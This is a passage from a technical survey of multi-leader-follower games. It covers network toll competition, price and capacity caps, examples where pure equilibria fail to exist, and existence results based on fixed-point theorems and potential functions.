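Acemoglu and Ozdaglar show that a pure equilibrium in tolls always exists when delays are linear. Harks and colleagues prove the same for users who must travel, and allow links to have delays even when empty. In their proof, an owner's profit may have kinks, but its slope only falls at them. This is because rival links that were empty begin to attract users as the owner raises its toll, so each further increase drives away more traffic. In the earlier example, the slope rose at the kink, which created two profit peaks.

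Steep delay functions can destroy the equilibrium. Suppose link 1 never has a delay, while link 2 has none until it carries a fixed share of traffic above one half, after which its delay rises almost vertically. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar check every pair of tolls:

- If both tolls are zero, owner 1 can charge a little and keep the users who don't fit on link 2.
- If the tolls are equal and positive, at least one owner gains by undercutting.
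- If link 1 is cheaper, it carries everyone, and its owner can charge more without losing anyone.
- If link 2 is cheaper, it is practically full, and its owner can charge more and lose almost no one.

Even a quadratic delay can be steep enough that no pair of tolls is stable. Harks and colleagues give an example in which users must travel, link 1 has delay x₁² and link 2 has none. Owner 2 can match owner 1's toll and carry everyone, or charge more and carry only some users. When owner 1 charges less than ¼, owner 2 prefers to charge between 4/9 and ½. But owner 1's best reply to such a toll is two thirds of it, which is more than ¼. When owner 1 charges more than ¼, owner 2 matches it, and owner 1 then wants to undercut. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that an equilibrium always exists in their model if owners can randomise.

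Even with linear delays, there may be several equilibria if one link would be empty without tolls. Harks and colleagues give an example with two links of delay x and a third of delay 6/5 + x/2. The first two owners keep their tolls just low enough that no one uses the third link. Many pairs of tolls achieve this, all adding up to 7/5. If the third link became congested more easily, with a slope above ⅔ instead of ½, its rivals would no longer set tolls that keep it out, and its owner would make a profit.

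### Toll caps

A cap on tolls can reduce total delay, but a cap that is too low can increase it. Suppose users must travel and the delays on the two links are x₁ and x₂ + ½. Without a cap, the tolls are 7/6 and 5/6 and total delay is about 0.722. With a cap of 1, only owner 1 has to lower its toll, and total delay falls to its minimum of about 0.719. With a cap of ½ or less, both owners charge the cap. Equal tolls don't affect which link users choose, so total delay rises to 0.75, the same as without tolls.

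Harks and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the best common toll cap when each link's delay is a linear function of its traffic plus a constant and every link would carry traffic without tolls. With two such links, the best cap keeps total delay to at most 8/7 times the minimum. For convex delays in general, the bound is twice the minimum, provided an equilibrium exists at every cap.

They also report a result by José Correa and co-authors on separate price caps for each link. On any network, some set of caps leads owners to charge exactly the cap and produces the efficient traffic pattern. Harks and Schedel (2019) note in *Capacity and Price Competition in Markets with Congestion Effects* that 12 operators run urban highways in Santiago de Chile under individual caps.

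### Owners who also choose capacity

Harks and Schedel let each owner choose a capacity as well as a price, subject to its own price cap. Doubling a link's capacity halves the part of its delay that comes from traffic. All users must buy from one of the owners.

An owner may have no best reply to its rivals' choices. If no rival offers any capacity, an owner with a tiny capacity still gets every user. It earns more the less capacity it builds, but nothing if it builds none. Standard existence proofs require best replies to exist, so Harks and Schedel use a different method. They show that a pure equilibrium always exists and is unique, apart from the prices of owners who build nothing.

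The equilibrium can be extremely inefficient. In one example, a low-cost owner could serve everyone at a total cost of 2, counting delay and capacity. But its price cap is low, so it saves money by building very little capacity. Its link becomes so congested that some users switch to a rival with far higher costs. As the rival's costs increase, the total cost grows without limit.

### Recent applications

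*Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) applies a similar model to companies that sell access to language models. Customers divide their requests among providers according to price, speed and perceived quality, and providers slow down as they get busier. Each customer is large enough to affect congestion, and the customers have a unique equilibrium at any prices. Guo and colleagues set one provider's price while holding its rivals' prices fixed, so they do not find an equilibrium among the providers. Their approximate method finds a price that earns over 95% of the optimal profit, in less than 5% of the computing time of an exhaustive search.

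They call even this one-provider problem intractable, but the result they cite shows that MPECs are hard in general, not that setting a single price is hard. *A Catalog of Formulations for the Network Pricing Problem* (2021) notes, however, that setting many tolls is NP-hard for one owner with one user, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose yes-answers can be checked quickly.

Owners may not know the demand for their service. Zai and Berry (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion*, simulate firms that learn prices by trial and error. The firms all use the same congested resource, so every customer suffers the same delay and picks the cheapest firm. Congestion therefore doesn't soften competition, although it does when each owner has a separate link. *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026) studies a mixed case, in which an established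 wireless company has its own congestion cost and the entrants share a different one.

Zai and Berry's firms choose from ten prices between 0.05 and 0.95. With two firms, both charging 0.15 is an equilibrium, because a firm earns more from half the customers at 0.15 than from all of them at 0.05. With three firms, each has only a third of the customers and gains by undercutting, so 0.05 is the only equilibrium price. Two firms with no memory of past prices learned to charge 0.15. Firms that remembered earlier rounds sometimes charged more, and when they also stopped experimenting sooner, prices reached about 0.35. Such prices are not an equilibrium of the one-round game, but firms that meet repeatedly can respond to a rival's price cut in later rounds. Three firms learned to charge 0.05 in the reported run, although Zai and Berry note that less experimentation can raise prices with three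 firms too.

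## Why does an equilibrium sometimes fail to exist?

In this section, "equilibrium" means a pure equilibrium. In one of the road examples above, no pair of tolls was stable because owner 2's best toll jumped when owner 1's toll passed ¼. The same thing can happen in a much simpler game with a single follower whose best response is unique and never jumps. Another problem arises when the followers have several equilibria, because each leader must guess which one will occur.

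### Two leaders with opposite interests

Pang and Fukushima (2005), in *Quasi-variational inequalities, generalized Nash equilibria, and multi-leader-follower games*, present a game with two leaders and one follower, which they credit to Benjamin Hobbs, a researcher on electricity markets. The leaders choose x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The follower then chooses y, which can't be negative, to minimise

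y(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ½y².

The derivative is zero at y = 1 − x₁ − x₂. If that number is negative, the follower chooses zero instead, so

y = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

Leader 1 minimises ½x₁ + y, and leader 2 minimises −½x₂ − y. Leader 1 therefore wants y to be small, and leader 2 wants it to be large.

Leader 1's best choice is x₁ = 1 − x₂, the smallest x₁ at which y is zero. While y is positive, raising x₁ by one unit adds a direct penalty of 1/2 but lowers y by one unit, which benefits leader 1 more. Once y is zero, raising x₁ further only adds to the penalty.

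Each unit of x₂ lowers leader 2's cost by ½, but while y is positive, the resulting fall in y also raises that cost by 1. Leader 2's cost therefore rises by (1 − x₁)/2 as x₂ goes from 0 to 1 − x₁, then falls by x₁/2 as x₂ goes from 1 − x₁ to 1, so its minimum is at 0 or 1. Leader 2 chooses x₂ = 0 if x₁ < ½ and x₂ = 1 if x₁ > ½, and is indifferent between the two if x₁ = ½.

These best replies never meet. Leader 2 only ever chooses 0 or 1, and leader 1 answers each with the opposite number, which makes leader 2 want to switch:

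| x₁ | x₂ | y | Leader 1's cost | Leader 2's cost | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Leader 1, to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | Leader 2, to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −½ | Leader 1, to 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ | Leader 2, to 0 |

The follower has only one best response, so optimistic and pessimistic leaders behave alike. *A characterization of subgame perfect equilibria in single-leader multi-follower games* (Caruso, Ceparano and Quartieri, 2026) uses the example to show that a game with two leaders may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

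### Why a unique response is not enough

Nash's existence theorem, which Lignola and Morgan (2022) restate in *Multi-Leader-Common-Follower games with pessimistic leaders*, assumes that each leader chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, that costs are continuous, and that each leader's cost is quasi-convex in that leader's own choice. When that choice is a single number, quasi-convexity means that the cost never rises and then falls. The example meets every condition except quasi-convexity, which fails only for leader 2. As x₂ goes from 0 to 1, leader 2's cost rises to a peak at x₂ = 1 − x₁ and then falls.

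Leader 1's cost has a kink at the same place, but the kink is the bottom of a V. The follower's response y is a convex function of the leaders' choices. Leader 1's cost adds y, which keeps it convex, while leader 2's cost subtracts y, which makes it concave. A concave cost is lowest at one end of the interval, so leader 2's best choice can jump from one end to the other.

At x₁ = ½, leader 2's only best replies are 0 and 1. Pang and Fukushima point out that if the gap between them were filled in, the two leaders' best-reply curves would cross at (½, ½). But x₂ = ½ is leader 2's worst choice when x₁ = ½, with a cost of −¼ instead of −½. The crossing makes sense only if leader 2 may randomise between 0 and 1.

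No equilibrium exists here because y can't be negative. Without that constraint, the follower would always choose 1 − x₁ − x₂, and both leaders' costs would be linear. Leader 1 would choose 1, leader 2 would choose 0, and neither would want to change. With the constraint, y stays at 0 when leader 2 raises x₂ from that point, so leader 2 chooses 1 instead. Slightly smoothing the kink in the follower's response would not restore an equilibrium, since leader 2's cost would still be highest somewhere in the middle of its range.

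The example also does not depend on leader 2 gaining exactly ½ from each unit of x₂. If the gain is a instead, with 0 < a < 1, leader 2 switches from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 1 when x₁ passes 1 − a, and there is still no equilibrium. The direct gain makes up for the fall in y only when a is at least 1. Choosing x₂ = 1 is then optimal for leader 2 whatever leader 1 does, and x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 is an equilibrium.

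A single leader facing this follower would always have an optimal choice, because a continuous cost on a closed interval has a lowest point even if it also has a peak. With two leaders, there may be no pair of choices that are best replies to each other, even if each leader has a best reply to everything the other might do. Pang and Fukushima regard this as typical of games with several leaders, because complementarity conditions on the followers generally make the leaders' problems non-convex.

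One can also try to repair the game by giving each leader a simpler description of the follower. In one version, a leader may expect any y between 0 and 1 that is at least 1 − x₁ − x₂. The unique equilibrium is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but leader 1 expects y = 0 while leader 2 expects y = 1. The follower would actually choose 0. In another version, y must equal 1 − x₁ − x₂ exactly, and leaders may not make choices that would push it below zero. The unique equilibrium is then x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and both leaders correctly expect y = 0. This is an equilibrium only because leader 2 is not allowed to raise x₂. In the original game, raising x₂ would cut leader 2's cost by ½.

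### When the followers have several equilibria

Suppose two companies, A and B, each own a platform and decide whether to invest 0.4 in it. Two users see these decisions, and then each chooses a platform. The users care only about choosing the same platform. A company that has invested earns 1 if both users choose its platform. A company that has not invested earns nothing.

The investments don't affect what the users want, so whatever the companies do, the users have the same two pure equilibria, one where both choose A and one where both choose B.

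An optimistic company expects the users to choose its platform, so it expects to make 0.6 by investing. Both companies therefore invest, and this is the only equilibrium among optimistic leaders. Together they expect to make 1.2. But the users can settle on only one platform, so one company makes 0.6, the other loses 0.4, and the total is 0.2.

Researchers disagree on whether an outcome should count as an equilibrium if the leaders expect different responses from the followers. Pang and Fukushima find such expectations reasonable, because the followers' behaviour is uncertain when they have several equilibria. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2013), in *On the consistency of leaders' conjectures in hierarchical games*, object that the followers' equilibrium may be a physical quantity to be exchanged, and ask whether an equilibrium with conflicting conjectures "is even sensible". In an electricity market,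 for instance, a network can't deliver two different amounts of power at once. Kulkarni and Shanbhag propose a modified game in which the leaders' conjectures must match.

The platform game has no equilibrium even if we only require the companies' conjectures to match at the equilibrium. If both companies expect the users to choose A, company B can do better by investing and expecting them to switch to B, which the optimistic definition allows. The same is true of company A if both expect the users to choose B.

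Subgame perfection removes the conflict by giving all the leaders one response rule. The outcome then depends on the rule:

| How the users respond | Who invests in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Always choose A | Only A |
| Choose whichever company invested, or A if both did | Only A |
| Choose whichever company did not invest, or A if both did | Neither |
| Choose A if both invested, and B otherwise | No equilibrium |

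When neither company invests, the users' choice doesn't matter because nobody earns anything. Every rule in the table is legitimate because, under each one, all the users always choose the same platform as each other.

Under the last rule, whatever the companies decide, one of them gains by switching. If both invest, the users choose A, so B loses money and would rather not invest. If only A invests, the users choose B, so A would rather not invest. If neither invests, B gains by investing, and if only B invests, A gains by investing. The whole game still has subgame-perfect equilibria, because the other rules produce them.

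No rule supports the optimistic outcome, as with the two sellers who both charged 10, because the company that the users reject would do better by staying out. Caruso and colleagues note that with several leaders, optimistic and pessimistic solutions are generally unrelated to subgame perfection.

With one leader, outcomes between the optimistic and pessimistic extremes can also be subgame-perfect. In an example from the same paper, a leader chooses P or Q, and two followers then play one of two equilibria. The leader's payoff is 0 or 2 after P, and 1 or 3 after Q. Optimistic and pessimistic leaders both choose Q. But choosing P and receiving 2 is also a subgame-perfect outcome if the followers would have answered Q with the equilibrium that gives the leader 1. Caruso and colleagues prove that, under standard continuity and convexity conditions, the subgame-perfect outcomes are exactly those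 in which the followers play an equilibrium and the leader's payoff lies between the pessimistic and optimistic values. Having several follower equilibria makes a single leader's payoff harder to predict, but under these conditions it doesn't prevent an equilibrium from existing.

### Why pessimistic leaders may have no best choice

If both platform companies are pessimistic, each expects users to choose the other platform, so neither invests. This is an equilibrium, and it is easy to find because each company has only two options. When leaders choose from a continuous range, pessimism can leave a leader with no best choice.

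Suppose a seller with no costs faces one buyer, who will pay up to 10 for a single unit. At a price of exactly 10 the buyer is indifferent, and a pessimistic seller assumes that the buyer will walk away. The seller therefore expects to earn p at any price p below 10, and nothing at 10. There is no highest price below 10, so the seller has no best price and no equilibrium exists. An optimistic seller assumes that the buyer will buy at 10, and so charges 10.

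This difference between optimists and pessimists holds in general. Suppose the leaders' choices approach some profile x, and the followers' equilibria along the way approach y. If the followers' payoffs are continuous and their options don't change abruptly, y is an equilibrium at x. But S(x) may also contain equilibria that are not limits of those along the way, as when the buyer becomes willing to refuse at exactly 10. An optimistic leader can ignore these extra equilibria or benefit from them, but a pessimistic leader must plan for the worst of them, so its payoff can suddenly drop at x.

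*Approximations in Multi-Leader-Multi-Follower Games via Variational Inequalities* (Lignola and Morgan, 2026) gives an example in which two leaders choose x₁ and x₂ and two followers choose y₁ and y₂, all between 0 and 1. Follower 1 chooses y₁ to minimise x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. If x₁ is positive, however small, follower 1 chooses y₁ = 0. If x₁ is zero, follower 1 is indifferent and may choose any y₁. Follower 2 is always indifferent, because the quantity it minimises, y₁(x₁ + x₂), doesn't depend on y₂.

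Leader 1's cost is x₁ + x₂ + y₁. If leader 1 is pessimistic, it expects to pay

- 1 + x₂ if x₁ = 0, because y₁ might be 1
- x₁ + x₂ if x₁ is positive, because y₁ will be 0.

Leader 1 wants the smallest positive x₁, but no such number exists. It therefore has no best reply to any x₂, so there is no pessimistic equilibrium. The leaders' costs are linear, and competition between them doesn't cause the failure, since a single leader with these costs would also have no optimal choice.

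The same game does have subgame-perfect equilibria. If the followers' rule is to choose y₁ = 0 even when x₁ = 0, leader 1 can safely choose x₁ = 0. Leader 2's cost, ½(x₁ + y₁) − x₁, doesn't depend on x₂, so any x₂ completes the equilibrium.

A sudden jump in costs doesn't always rule out a pessimistic equilibrium. In Lignola and Morgan's earlier paper, a single follower minimises x₁x₂y, so it is indifferent whenever either leader chooses zero. The leaders' costs are x₁x₂ + y + x₂ and x₁x₂ + y + x₁. If both choose zero, each has a worst-case cost of 1. Neither can reduce it alone, because x₁x₂ stays at zero unless both move. So (0, 0) is a pessimistic equilibrium, although both leaders' costs would be close to zero if they each chose a small positive number.

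### Relaxing the followers' equilibrium

When no best choice exists, a leader can still choose a strategy that is almost best. *Computing a Pessimistic Stackelberg Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* gives an algorithm for finding one when there is a single leader. The algorithm computes the highest value the leader can approach and, if no strategy reaches it, finds one that falls short by no more than a chosen amount.

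With several leaders, each leader's choice must be almost best given the others' choices. To handle this, Lignola and Morgan relax the followers' equilibrium conditions by a small tolerance ε, so that a pessimistic leader prepares for slightly imperfect responses as well as exact equilibria. Bad responses then no longer appear suddenly at a single point, because milder versions of them are already possible nearby.

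With one follower, the relaxed responses are those whose cost is within ε of the lowest possible. With several, the obvious extension is to accept any responses from which no follower could gain more than ε. Lignola and Morgan note that this may fail to remove the jump unless the followers' costs meet further conditions. They turn instead to a test named after the mathematician George Minty. If Fⱼ is follower j's cost, a joint response y passes the relaxed test when, for every alternative response v,

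Σⱼ (∂Fⱼ/∂yⱼ)(x, v) · (yⱼ − vⱼ) ≤ ε.

The sum measures how the followers' costs begin to change if each follower moves its choice from v towards y. With ε = 0, the test requires that such a move never raises the sum at first, wherever the followers start.

In the example with two followers, the test comes down to x₁y₁ ≤ ε. The worst y₁ that leader 1 has to fear is therefore 1 if x₁ is at most ε, and ε/x₁ if x₁ is larger. Leader 1's worst-case cost is now continuous. For x₁ above ε, it is

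x₁ + x₂ + ε/x₁.

If ε is below ¼, leader 1's worst-case loss is lowest at x₁ = √ε. Leader 2 is still indifferent about x₂, so x₁ = √ε with any x₂ is an equilibrium of the relaxed game. Lignola and Morgan call this equilibrium an approximate solution. For ε = 0.01, leader 1 chooses 0.1 and its worst-case loss is 0.2 + x₂. For ε = 0.0001, it chooses 0.01 and the loss is 0.02 + x₂.

As ε shrinks to zero, so does x₁ = √ε. A limit of approximate solutions is a viscosity solution if the relaxed worst-case values also converge to the lowest value the leaders could approach in the original game. Here the viscosity solutions are x₁ = 0 with any x₂.

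### Which games have these solutions

The existence proofs require a weighted potential game. In such a game, each leader's cost has the form

Lᵢ(x, y) = βᵢΠ(x, y) + Ψᵢ(x₋ᵢ),

where the weight βᵢ is positive and Π is the same function for every leader. The last term depends only on the other leaders' choices, so leader i can't affect it. Every leader is therefore trying to lower Π. In the example, Π = x₁ + y₁, with weights 1 and ½.

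This turns the search for an equilibrium into a single minimisation. If a profile x minimises the relaxed worst-case value of Π, no leader can lower its own relaxed worst-case cost by deviating. This argument doesn't require the leaders' costs to be convex, so a peak like the one in leader 2's cost in Pang and Fukushima's game would not invalidate it. Lignola and Morgan prove that approximate and viscosity solutions exist for one follower under continuity and convexity conditions, and their 2026 paper extends the result to several followers with differentiable costs. Morgan (2024), in *On existence and approximations of solutions and bilevel Nash equilibria*, shows that a slightly different relaxation, with responses strictly within the tolerance, works without convexity conditions on the followers' costs.

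But a viscosity solution need not be an equilibrium. At x₁ = 0, leader 1's true worst-case cost is 1 + x₂, and it could save almost 1 by choosing a tiny positive number. The low cost that justifies the solution is a limit that no choice of x₁ attains. A leader using the method would do better to stop at an approximate solution such as x₁ = 0.1, where the true worst-case cost is 0.1 + x₂ and no deviation could save more than 0.1.

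A game's viscosity solutions can also include both equilibria and points that are not equilibria. In the game where the follower minimises x₁x₂y, they include every profile in which at least one leader chooses zero. One of these is the pessimistic equilibrium (0, 0). Another is (0, 1), which is not an equilibrium because leader 1 expects a loss of 2 and could reduce it to little more than 1 by raising x₁ slightly.

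The method also replaces the competing leaders with one imaginary leader. Morgan describes a viscosity solution as a limit of choices whose values approach what this leader, who is pessimistic and has cost Π, could guarantee. This makes sense only if the real leaders' interests are closely aligned. Since the weights are positive, all leaders must agree on which of two follower responses is better at each x. Pang and Fukushima's game does not meet this condition because one leader wants a low y and the other wants a high y. Neither does the platform game, nor a game in which each seller earns its own price times its own sales. For games outside the class, Lignola and Morgan warn that relaxing the follower's response may not produce even an approximate solution.

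Lignola and Morgan also restrict the followers by assuming that at every x some response passes Minty's test exactly. The two platform users do not satisfy this assumption, even if they can randomise. The test rules out any response that moves noticeably towards B from both choosing A, or towards A from both choosing B. If each user gains 1 from matching the other, no response passes with a tolerance below 1.

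## Which conditions guarantee an equilibrium?

There are two main ways to prove that the leaders have a pure equilibrium. The first applies a fixed-point theorem to the leaders' best replies and usually requires the followers to have a single equilibrium. The second finds one function that every leader is in effect trying to lower, and can work even if the followers have several equilibria.

### The fixed-point theorem

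In 1952, Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan extended Nash's theorem to games in which players choose from continuous ranges, the version used above for Pang and Fukushima's game. Stated for payoffs instead of costs, it requires closed, bounded and convex choice sets, and continuous payoffs that are quasi-concave in the player's own choice.

The proof uses each player's set of best replies to the others' choices. Closed, bounded choice sets and continuous payoffs ensure that every player has a best reply and that a limit of best replies is also a best reply. Quasi-concavity ensures that the set of best replies is convex. Under these conditions, there is a profile in which every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, which makes it an equilibrium.

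*A method for multi-leader-multi-follower games by smoothing the followers' response function* applies the theorem to the leaders' reduced payoffs. The choice sets usually meet the theorem's conditions. Continuity is also easy to establish if the followers always have exactly one equilibrium, because their responses then have only one possible limit as the leaders' choices approach a given profile. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2014), in *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games*, note that most known existence results cover this case.

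Quasi-concavity is much harder to check. It can fail even when each follower solves a convex problem, because convexity only describes how a follower's cost depends on that follower's own choice. The leader's reduced payoff depends on how the follower's best choice changes with the leaders' choices. In Pang and Fukushima's example, the follower minimises a simple convex quadratic, yet leader 2's reduced cost rises and then falls.

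If the follower's response y(x) is convex, and a leader's payoff is jointly concave in x and y and never increases with y, then the leader's reduced payoff is concave. *Solving Quadratic Multi-Leader-Follower Games by Smoothing the Follower's Best Response* (2018) studies games in which the follower's response is a maximum of convex functions, and therefore convex. It proves that these games have an equilibrium when the leaders' choice sets are closed and bounded.

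A convex response can have the opposite effect when leaders prefer large responses, as sellers who post prices usually do. In the earlier example with one seller and two buyers, demand was a convex function of price, and the seller's profit had two peaks. But when the leaders and followers are rival producers, a leader wants the followers to produce little, so a convex response helps.

### Markets where firms choose quantities

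Suppose n leaders and m followers sell the same good. The price is a − Q, where Q is total output, and each unit costs c. If the leaders together produce X and the followers together produce Y, a follower that produces y earns

y(a − c − X − Y).

This is highest when y = a − c − X − Y, so each follower produces an amount equal to the margin (the price minus the unit cost). All followers therefore produce the same amount, y = (a − c − X)/(m + 1). Since the margin equals y, leader i's reduced payoff is

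xᵢ(a − c − X)/(m + 1).

Dividing by m + 1 lowers the leader's profit but doesn't change which output is best. Leader i's best output satisfies xᵢ = a − c − X, so all the leaders produce the same amount, and in equilibrium

x = (a − c)/(n + 1) and y = (a − c)/((n + 1)(m + 1)).

Each leader produces what it would if there were no followers. With two leaders, two followers and a − c = 90, each leader produces 30, each follower produces 10, and the margin is 10. Each leader earns 300 and each follower 100. If all four firms moved at once, each would produce 18 and earn 324.

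With n leaders and m followers, leading is better than moving at the same time as everyone else only if m is greater than n² − 1. A single leader gains with any number of followers, but two leaders need at least four.

When the leaders produce so much that the followers produce nothing, the formula for the followers' output no longer applies, and an extra unit from a leader lowers the price by 1 instead of 1/(m + 1). The leader's profit then falls faster, so its reduced payoff remains concave and the fixed-point theorem applies. Kulkarni and Shanbhag solve a version with quadratic costs, and their formula reduces to the one above when those costs are zero.

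### Other demand curves and costs

With linear demand and constant unit costs, the followers' total output is a convex function of the leaders' total output. Sherali's *A Multiple Leader Stackelberg Model and Analysis* (1984) gives more general conditions under which this function is convex and differentiable. Sherali proves that an equilibrium exists and is unique when the leaders have identical convex costs, and gives further results for linear demand with linear or quadratic costs.

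DeMiguel and Xu (2009) study leaders who may have different costs and know only the probabilities of different demand curves, as in the telecommunications model mentioned earlier (*A stochastic multiple-leader Stackelberg Model*). If a leader's profit is concave under every demand curve, its expected profit is concave too, because an average of concave functions is concave. DeMiguel and Xu prove that an equilibrium exists and is unique, but their proof assumes that the followers' total response is convex. This doesn't always hold, as Julien (2016) points out in *On Noncooperative Oligopoly Equilibrium in the Multiple Leader-Follower Game*, so DeMiguel and Xu resort to linear demand.

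Julien's paper, which a journal published in 2017, aims to avoid that assumption. It allows any firm to have different costs from the others, and requires that

- the price falls as total output rises, and so does each firm's marginal revenue
- a firm's marginal cost may fall as it produces more, but more slowly than the price does
- the price at zero output is above every firm's marginal cost, while at some large output it is below every firm's marginal cost.

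How much a leader's extra output lowers the price depends on how the followers react. With linear demand and two followers with constant unit costs, an extra unit from a leader lowers the price by only ⅓, so the leader's marginal cost must not fall by ⅓ or more per unit. Julien concludes that an equilibrium with positive output exists and is unique.

The working paper's proof has a gap, however, because it treats the slope of the followers' response as constant when calculating how a leader's marginal profit changes with output. If the response is linear or convex, the missing term only makes the leader's profit more concave, and the argument still works. If the response is concave somewhere, there can be more than one equilibrium.

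Suppose there are two leaders and one follower, a − c is again 90, and the follower can produce at most 18 units. The follower's output is the smaller of 18 and (90 − X)/2. This response is unique and continuous, but it is concave, since it is flat at first and then falls. The game has two equilibria:

| | Low-output equilibrium | High-output equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Each leader produces | 24 | 30 |
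| The follower produces | 18 | 15 |
| Margin | 24 | 15 |
| Each leader earns | 576 | 450 |
| Most a leader could earn at its other profit peak | 544.5, by producing 33 | 441, by producing 21 |

Julien's assumptions require smooth costs, which rules out a strict capacity limit. But they allow a follower whose marginal cost rises smoothly and very steeply just above 18 units, and the two equilibria then remain almost unchanged. Uniqueness therefore requires a further condition, such as a convex response.

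Julien also gives an example that is supposed to have no equilibrium because the followers' marginal costs fall too quickly, but it has one in which the followers produce nothing. The price is 1 − Q, the leaders have no costs, and the followers' marginal costs are 0.5 − y₁ and 0.6 − y₂. In the equilibrium, each leader produces ⅓, the price is ⅓, and neither follower can profit by entering. The example only rules out equilibria in which both followers produce, because no pair of positive outputs satisfies both of their best replies, 0.5 − X − y₂ and 0.4 − X − y₁.

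Mallozzi and Messalli (2017), in *Multi-Leader Multi-Follower Model with Aggregative Uncertainty*, extend DeMiguel and Xu's model to games in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the total of everyone's choices, such as countries choosing their emissions. They assume that a leader's payoff is concave when the followers' choices are fixed, and state that the leader's expected payoff is still concave once the followers react. They justify this with a rule for differentiating under an integral, but that rule shows only that the expected payoff is smooth. In the capacity example, a leader's profit is concave when the follower's output is fixed but can have two peaks once the follower reacts.

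### Potential functions

If the followers have several equilibria, the fixed-point approach faces another problem. Kulkarni and Shanbhag explain that the responses a leader can expect may change abruptly when a rival moves, so a limit of best replies may no longer be a best reply. Using a potential function avoids the need to study best replies.

The simplest case is when each profile of leaders' choices has a single response and the reduced payoffs have a potential. In the quantity game with two leaders and two followers, the potential is

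⅓[90(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂]

as long as the followers are producing. It is largest when both leaders produce 30, which is the equilibrium. The reduced payoffs of the two sellers in the earlier pricing example also have a potential, and it is largest when both prices are 10/3. But checking for such a potential usually requires a formula for the followers' response.

Kulkarni and Shanbhag therefore define a class of games that one can recognise without solving the followers' problem. In a quasi-potential game, leader i's cost has the form

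φᵢ(x) + h(x, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is leader i's conjecture about the followers. The functions φᵢ may differ, but they must have a common potential π(x). The function h must be the same for every leader.

Minimising π(x) + h(x, w) over all the leaders' choices x and all follower equilibria w in S(x) gives an equilibrium. Let (x*, w*) be a solution, and suppose every leader conjectures w*. If leader i switches to another choice and conjectures any follower equilibrium that could result, the new pair is also feasible in this minimisation, so π + h can't be lower there. The leader's own cost changes by exactly as much as π + h, so the leader can't gain by switching.

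An equilibrium exists whenever the minimum does, which is guaranteed if the costs are continuous and the set of feasible pairs (x, w) is non-empty, closed and bounded. The leaders' costs need not be convex, and the followers may have many equilibria. Because all the leaders conjecture the same response, the equilibrium is also subgame-perfect.

For pessimistic leaders, the same argument works if one minimises the worst-case value of π + h over the follower equilibria. But this worst-case value can be discontinuous, so the minimum may not exist.

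Kulkarni and Shanbhag apply the theorem to a communication network. The users are the leaders, and each chooses how much data to send. The network manager is the follower and decides how to route the traffic. Each user's payoff is the benefit from its own data minus the total congestion cost. Because that total is the same in every user's payoff, h is the same for all of them. If each payoff included only the user's own delay, h would generally differ between users, and the theorem would not apply.

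Like the weighted potential condition above, this requirement excludes most competition between sellers. The reduced payoffs of the quantity game have a potential, but even this game is not a quasi-potential game, because the followers' output Y lowers leader i's payoff by xᵢY, which depends on how much that leader sells.

Pang and Fukushima's game shows why h must be shared. Leader 1's cost includes +y and leader 2's includes −y, so no common h exists. The game does have a potential in the ordinary sense if one treats each leader's conjecture as a separate variable:

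½x₁ + y₁ − ½x₂ − y₂.

Both conjectures must equal the follower's actual response, so y₁ and y₂ cancel, and the potential is minimized at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. But leader 2 would gain ½ by switching to x₂ = 0. This switch raises the potential from −½ to 0 because the potential also includes the increase in y₁, which matters only to leader 1.

If the leaders agreed about y, there would be an equilibrium. Kulkarni and Shanbhag work through two variants:

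- If both leaders want y to be small, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 is an equilibrium. Both leaders' reduced costs are convex, so the fixed-point theorem also applies.
- If both leaders want y to be large, x₁ = x₂ = 0 is an equilibrium. The reduced costs are not convex in this case, so the potential does work that the standard convexity argument can't.

### Making every leader satisfy all the constraints

Kulkarni and Shanbhag's 2012 paper changes the game by requiring each leader to keep its rivals' conjectures about the followers' response correct, as well as its own. A leader takes its rivals' conjectures as given and may switch to a new choice only if those conjectures would still be follower equilibria afterwards.

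This modification makes existence much easier to prove. If the leaders' costs have an ordinary potential in their choices and conjectures, any feasible profile that minimises the potential is an equilibrium of the modified game. Every equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the modified game, because the modification only removes possible deviations.

In Pang and Fukushima's example, the modified game has an equilibrium at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where both leaders expect y = 0. Leader 2 would still like to switch to x₂ = 0, but that would make y = 1 and leader 1's conjecture wrong. Leader 2 cannot switch because x₂ = 1 is the only choice that keeps the conjecture correct.

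Nothing obvious would enforce this rule in a market, where a firm can change its output or price even if that makes a rival's forecast wrong. The equilibrium exists because the modified game forbids leader 2's profitable deviation, so it doesn't predict what leaders who are free to deviate would do.

The modified game also has too many equilibria. Suppose x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.3, so that y = 0.5. If either leader changes its choice, y changes and the other leader's conjecture becomes wrong, so neither leader can move and the profile is an equilibrium. The same is true of every profile with x₁ + x₂ below 1, which is half of all possible profiles.

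Minimising the potential selects one of these equilibria, which may not be an equilibrium of the original game. In the quantity game with quadratic costs, each leader produces 4 in equilibrium, but Kulkarni and Shanbhag's formula for the minimum of the potential gives 5. When both leaders produce 5, each earns 12.5, but in the original game either could earn about 14.1 by cutting its own output to 3.75.

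Kulkarni and Shanbhag present the modified game as either an alternative model or a step towards solving the original. For the second use, they give a test based on Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much a leader would gain if a constraint were slightly relaxed. Suppose a point satisfies the first-order conditions of the modified game, and the multipliers on the extra constraints, which involve rivals' conjectures, are all zero. The point then also satisfies the corresponding conditions of the original game. If the leaders' problems are convex, it is an equilibrium of the original game.

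If the leaders have separate followers, the game doesn't need to be modified, because a leader's choice can't make its rivals' conjectures wrong. The original game then has an equilibrium if the leaders' costs have an ordinary potential and that potential attains a minimum.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

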